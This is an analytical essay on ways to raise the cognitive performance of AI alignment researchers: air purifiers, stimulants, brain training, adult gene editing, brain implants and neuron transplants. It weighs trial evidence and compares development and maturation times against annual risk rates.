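*Short-term indoor fine particulate matter exposure impedes cognitive performance* (Zhou, Huebner and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best trials of something an office could do tomorrow, which is run an air purifier. The 90 participants were aged 18 to 40, and nearly all had a master's degree. Each took a set of computerised tests twice in a climate-controlled room in London while candles burned. In one session, an air purifier kept fine particles down to 1.7 micrograms per cubic metre. In the other, the purifier had a fake filter and the level was 31, close to the average that people breathe worldwide. The order of the sessions was random, and the participants didn't know which was which.

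Participants scored an average of 471 out of 800 in the clean air and 405 in the polluted air, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. On an IQ scale that would be 9 points, but these were not IQ tests. Clean air mainly improved memory and attention, and had no significant effect on reasoning. The only reasoning test had three questions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

*Health Benefits of Air Purification*, a systematic review, describes four randomised trials in China in which purifiers improved adults' exam scores or cognitive performance, so the effect is probably real in polluted places. Purifiers seem to remove a handicap, because people in clean air perform as well as they can. Many alignment researchers work in cities such as San Francisco and London, where the air is usually much cleaner than in the trial's polluted session. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction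 in particles, which nobody has checked, cutting them from 8 micrograms to 2 would give about a fifth of the effect, or 0.12 standard deviations.

Cleaning the air is another measure that can have both a short lag and a long one. *School-Based Interventions to Support Healthy Indoor and Outdoor Environments for Children* reports two studies in which pupils did better on cognitive tests in classrooms with more ventilation, although such studies have inconsistent results overall. An immediate effect on children is little evidence of how able they will be as adults. But observational studies link air pollution in early life to lower ability later. If that link is causal, a city that cleaned its air in 2027 would help its adult researchers that year and, in the 2050s, the researchers who were born there in 2027.

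### Stimulants, sleep and supplements

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants as "smart drugs". In *Not so smart* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 adults methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. The trial was double-blind, so neither participants nor experimenters knew who had taken what. In each session the participants worked on eight knapsack problems, in which they were given the weight and value of each item on a list and had to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so people need a systematic approach.

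The drugs made people try harder but did not improve their results. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after the placebo. They solved about half the problems overall, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo. On the drugs, their solutions were slightly less valuable and their moves were more random. People who gained the most value per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. This is discouraging for alignment research, which may depend on its best people, though the trial tested only single, fairly high doses and one kind of puzzle.

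*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial in men, found that caffeine improved sustained attention and methylphenidate improved memory for things learned a day earlier. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure.

According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, modafinil helps sleep-deprived people's memory and alertness much more than it helps rested people's, but repeated doses don't stop performance from getting worse as the sleeplessness continues. The drug might help a tired researcher get through an afternoon, but sleep would probably help more.

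Treating a sleep disorder or iron deficiency also restores ability that someone has lost. Treatment can make a large difference, but only to researchers who have the problem. Creatine, a supplement that athletes take for their muscles, might improve thinking a little, but trials of this have mostly been small, with mixed results.

### Cognitive training

Training programmes are more ambitious because they aim to raise ability itself. Most have people practise tasks that strain working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of such training. Relative to comparison groups, people who trained improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on tests closer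 to intelligence, such as verbal ability and arithmetic.

An effect of less than 0.1 standard deviations is under 1.5 IQ points, and the true effect could be zero. People practiced for only about ten hours, and a longer course might do more, but the pattern suggests that people mostly get better at the tasks they practice.

Later reviews also found modest gains. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* combined six meta-analyses covering working memory training, mindfulness, exercise and video games, and found a small improvement in working memory. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cognitive Interventions* found an average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations for healthy people. That would equal 3 or 4 IQ points if it carried over to unfamiliar problems, but the meta-analysis of 87 studies gives little reason to expect that it would.

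### What a small gain would be worth

Even a tiny improvement can be valuable if it reaches the whole field. Suppose 3,000 people work on alignment and some cheap measure makes each of them 1% more productive. The field gains 30 person-years of work every year, starting now. That adds up to 150 person-years in five years, whereas the childhood programme in the earlier example, which eventually produced 1% more researchers, took until the end of 2066 to add as many.

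Air purifiers would also be cheap. At $200 a person, they would cost $600,000, or $20,000 for each extra person-year in the first year, compared with about $250,000 a year to employ somebody.

The 1% figure is weak because no trial has measured how any of these treatments affects research. The effect could be zero in an office where people already sleep well and breathe clean air. AI tools already speed up some researchers' work by far more than 1%. An organisation that hasn't checked its air should probably do so, but an office manager can arrange that, which leaves little for a large donor to fund.

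Benson-Tilsen also thinks small gains aren't enough. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), he dismisses good sleep, brain training and drugs sold as cognitive enhancers as "weaksauce" because they don't produce geniuses. He wants many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level nobody now alive would reach. If alignment needs such people, neither purifiers nor lead removal will help, though he supports lead removal for other reasons.

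### Editing genes in the adult brain

One proposal for a large gain is to edit the genes in an adult's brain cells. The online post *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* describes how its author had set the idea aside as impossible, then reconsidered it because of progress in AI, since editing adults might have an effect much sooner than selecting embryos.

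A doctor would inject trillions of editing proteins into the bloodstream, packed in fatty particles or harmless viruses that carry them into brain cells. In each cell, the proteins would change hundreds of genetic variants associated with lower intelligence to the versions associated with higher intelligence. By the proposal's estimate, IQ would rise by 20 to 100 points if the average brain cell received half of the desired edits.

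Benson-Tilsen is more cautious, putting the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 points), because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and many cells would not receive the edits. One sceptical commenter thought that perhaps 1% to 20% of the effect might remain once the brain has developed. On that estimate, edits that would add 50 points in an embryo would add 0.5 to 10 points in an adult.

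Scientists have made a single chosen edit in about 60% of the neurons in the brains of mice. Doctors treat sickle-cell disease by editing blood stem cells outside the body, and they treat one rare childhood disorder by injecting a working gene into the brain. Each treatment targets a single gene. Raising an adult's intelligence by gene editing would take hundreds of edits in billions of cells, and the editing proteins can damage DNA or provoke an immune reaction. Nobody has yet shown that such edits would improve an adult's thinking.

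### Brain implants

Implants have got further in people, but with a different aim. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes people with paralysis who use them to move a cursor, control a robotic arm or produce speech. In November 2026 Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that American regulators had allowed it to start its first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). People with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, may be eligible for the new trial.

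These devices detect what a person is trying to do and pass it to a machine. This can greatly help someone who cannot move or speak, but it doesn't make anyone better at thinking. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a direct link to a computer would help much with hard conceptual problems, because nobody knows how to write a program that usefully transforms a brain's signals.

He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between distant areas, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's brain. These fibres use a lot of energy, so fast long-distance communication presumably matters for human intelligence. Implants could add more of this communication by linking areas within one brain. They could also link several people's brains, an idea on Yudkowsky's 2023 list.

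According to Benson-Tilsen's overview, current brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect within one brain would probably need more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would be unacceptable at that scale. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, so it could be feasible soon. But it's unclear how much better they would think than two people who talk to each other.

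Others see a wider gap. According to one answer in *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence*, an implant would need something like 100,000 times Neuralink's capacity to match the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

### Restoring plasticity and adding neurons

Children learn some things more easily than adults, partly because their brains are more plastic, or easier to rewire. Drugs might restore some of this plasticity by reactivating the chemical signals that guide a young brain's development. In one small experiment, men who took valproate, an epilepsy drug, learned to identify musical notes better than men who took a placebo. This is weak evidence that such drugs would make adults better at research. Many of the long connections that a brain prunes in childhood may be permanently lost, and making an adult brain more plastic could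 damage memories or cause mental illness.

Surgeons could also add new cells. Benson-Tilsen describes transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, about 0.1% of the number a brain already has. Surgeons have put laboratory-grown cells into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and in small early trials the cells survived. But those cells mainly have to supply dopamine, a chemical the patients lack. Neurons for thinking would have to connect to the right neurons, and nobody knows how to ensure that. One critic who spent years on this research thinks wrongly connected neurons are worse than too few.

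### Why strong methods for adults might take decades

Benson-Tilsen says in *FAQ* that he would work on raising adults' cognitive performance if he thought a strong method could be ready within a couple of decades. He would probably leave reprogenetics to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do this. Without such an effort, he doubts that working on adults would be the faster route.

His first reason is a lack of data. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so scientists can find out which variants are associated with high intelligence without changing anyone's genome. No comparable population has had millions of electrodes implanted or its adult neurons reprogrammed. A researcher who tried one of these methods would wait perhaps a year for a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at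 philosophy.

Each experiment is also slow. A person with a better brain might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, and tests would have to distinguish these from the effects of practice. If the treatment failed, the next version might take years to build. Increasing the number of electrodes tenfold could take several years, and going from 10,000 to a million would require two such increases.

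The adult brain is also harder to change safely. A growing brain can often compensate for small genetic differences, because development evolved to produce a working brain despite them, but in an adult that process has largely finished. The skull and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, also make it hard to deliver anything to billions of neurons.

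Finally, Benson-Tilsen expects little commercial demand for methods that work on adults. Reprogenetics can draw on a large fertility industry and on parents' wish to protect their children from disease, and most of the technology would be the same whether parents were choosing for health or intelligence. The methods for adults, which are a mix of surgery, drugs and gene editing, have less in common with one another.

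These reasons don't apply equally to every method. Adult gene editing would use the same data on genes and intelligence as reprogenetics, although those data don't show which variants still matter after childhood. It could also attract funding as a treatment for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Neuralink already has commercial backing, but a device that moves a cursor can work with a tiny fraction of the connections that enhancement would need, so the market for such devices might not pay for developing the rest.

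Benson-Tilsen's exception for a Manhattan Project makes sense because money can buy more experiments at once. Suppose each experiment takes two years and has a 5% chance of finding a method that works. A team running one at a time would need 20 attempts on average, or 40 years. A programme running ten at a time would have a 40% chance of success in each two-year round and would need about five years on average. This assumes the ten experiments are different enough to succeed or fail independently, which may be optimistic.

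Actual spending is far below that level. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, while one philanthropic grant round for human enhancement had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million in 2026.

AI might do some of the work of a larger programme by designing better drugs, electrodes or gene-editing proteins, but it can't do much to shorten the wait for results. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* argues that even a superintelligent AI could not rush animal and human trials of treatments for ageing. The same probably applies to a treatment whose benefits take a year to appear, although AI could help researchers choose more promising treatments to test.

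### What adults have in their favour

Experimental treatments are easier to justify for adults than for embryos because adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen also considers changing the genomes of future children the most politically contentious approach. Regulators might still refuse to let surgeons operate on volunteers with healthy brains.

Experiments on adults also give results sooner. Even one that takes a year or two is much faster than waiting well over a decade for a child whose genes were chosen to be old enough for an adult intelligence test. Benson-Tilsen agrees that adult methods give quicker feedback, but argues that reprogenetics probably doesn't need to wait for such feedback, because existing people already show what the genes do. That seems right for variants that are common today, but it is less certain for unusual combinations of thousands of them, which might have effects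 not seen in any existing population.

Adult methods would also not need to reach many people. Benson-Tilsen wants reprogenetics to be available on a large scale partly because wisdom, creativity and persistence are harder to raise than intelligence, so some of the children would have to have them by chance. A programme for adults could choose alignment researchers who have already shown these qualities, so a few hundred operations might be enough. But if an operation went wrong, the field could lose one of its best researchers.

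The strongest reason to consider adults is that if AGI comes in ten years, nothing that starts before birth can help in time. An adult method found in the next five years still could, though the chance of finding one is poor.

### Development time and maturation time

Adult and childhood methods are slow for different reasons. Development time is how long it takes to invent a method and show that it works, and maturation time is how long it then takes the people who receive it to do useful research. Early-life interventions need almost no development, since people already know how to iodise salt and remove lead paint, but their maturation time is very long. Strong adult methods have a long development time and a short maturation time. Reprogenetics is slow in both ways, because the technology must be developed and the children must then grow up.

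The table gives one middle case for each, and the chance that the research starts before the cut-off date. The development times are guesses. The maturation times include any pregnancy, and assume that people start research at 20 for reprogenetics, as its advocates hope, and at 26 for early-life interventions.

| Method | Development and rollout | Maturation | Total | In time at 2% annual hazard | At 5% | At 20% |
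|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air for current researchers | 1 year | None | 1 year | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Strong adult method, very large programme | 10 | 3 years | 13 | 77% | 51% | 5% |
| Strong adult method, modest funding | 30 | 3 | 33 | 51% | 18% | 0.06% |
| Early-life intervention | 3 | 27 | 30 | 55% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Reprogenetics | 10 | 21 | 31 | 53% | 20% | 0.1% |

As Benson-Tilsen argues, a strong adult method arrives about as late as reprogenetics if funding is modest. With a very large programme, it arrives 18 years sooner. The table leaves out the chance that a method never works, which is high for adult methods, but the 18-year lead partly makes up for this. At a 5% hazard, an adult method could be two and a half times less likely to work than reprogenetics and still have the same chance of producing something in time. At 20%, it could be 55 times less likely to work.

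Uncertainty about development time also favours adult methods. Suppose a method is equally likely to take 5 or 55 years to develop, and people then need 3 years to make use of it. The average total is 33 years, the same as in the modest-funding row. But at a 20% hazard, the chance of being in time is about 8%, more than 100 times the figure in the table, because the total might be only 8 years. Improving childhood environments can't produce researchers that quickly, because children take longer to grow up.

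Early success doesn't have to be likely for work on adults to compare well with an early-life intervention. If there were a 1% chance of having the method in 5 years, and no chance of having it later, the probability of being in time would be about 0.17%, slightly more than for an early-life intervention at the same hazard. The gain for each person would also be far larger than 3 IQ points. It is hard to say whether current work on adults offers even a 1% chance, since Benson-Tilsen knows of no feasible method that he has strong reason to expect to work.

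If the hazard is closer to 2%, speed matters much less than whether a method works. A very large adult programme is then only about 1.4 times as likely as reprogenetics to be in time, so it would need nearly the same odds of working as reprogenetics to be worth choosing. Childhood programmes would then compete mainly with reprogenetics, and with fellowships and hiring, which require no new inventions.
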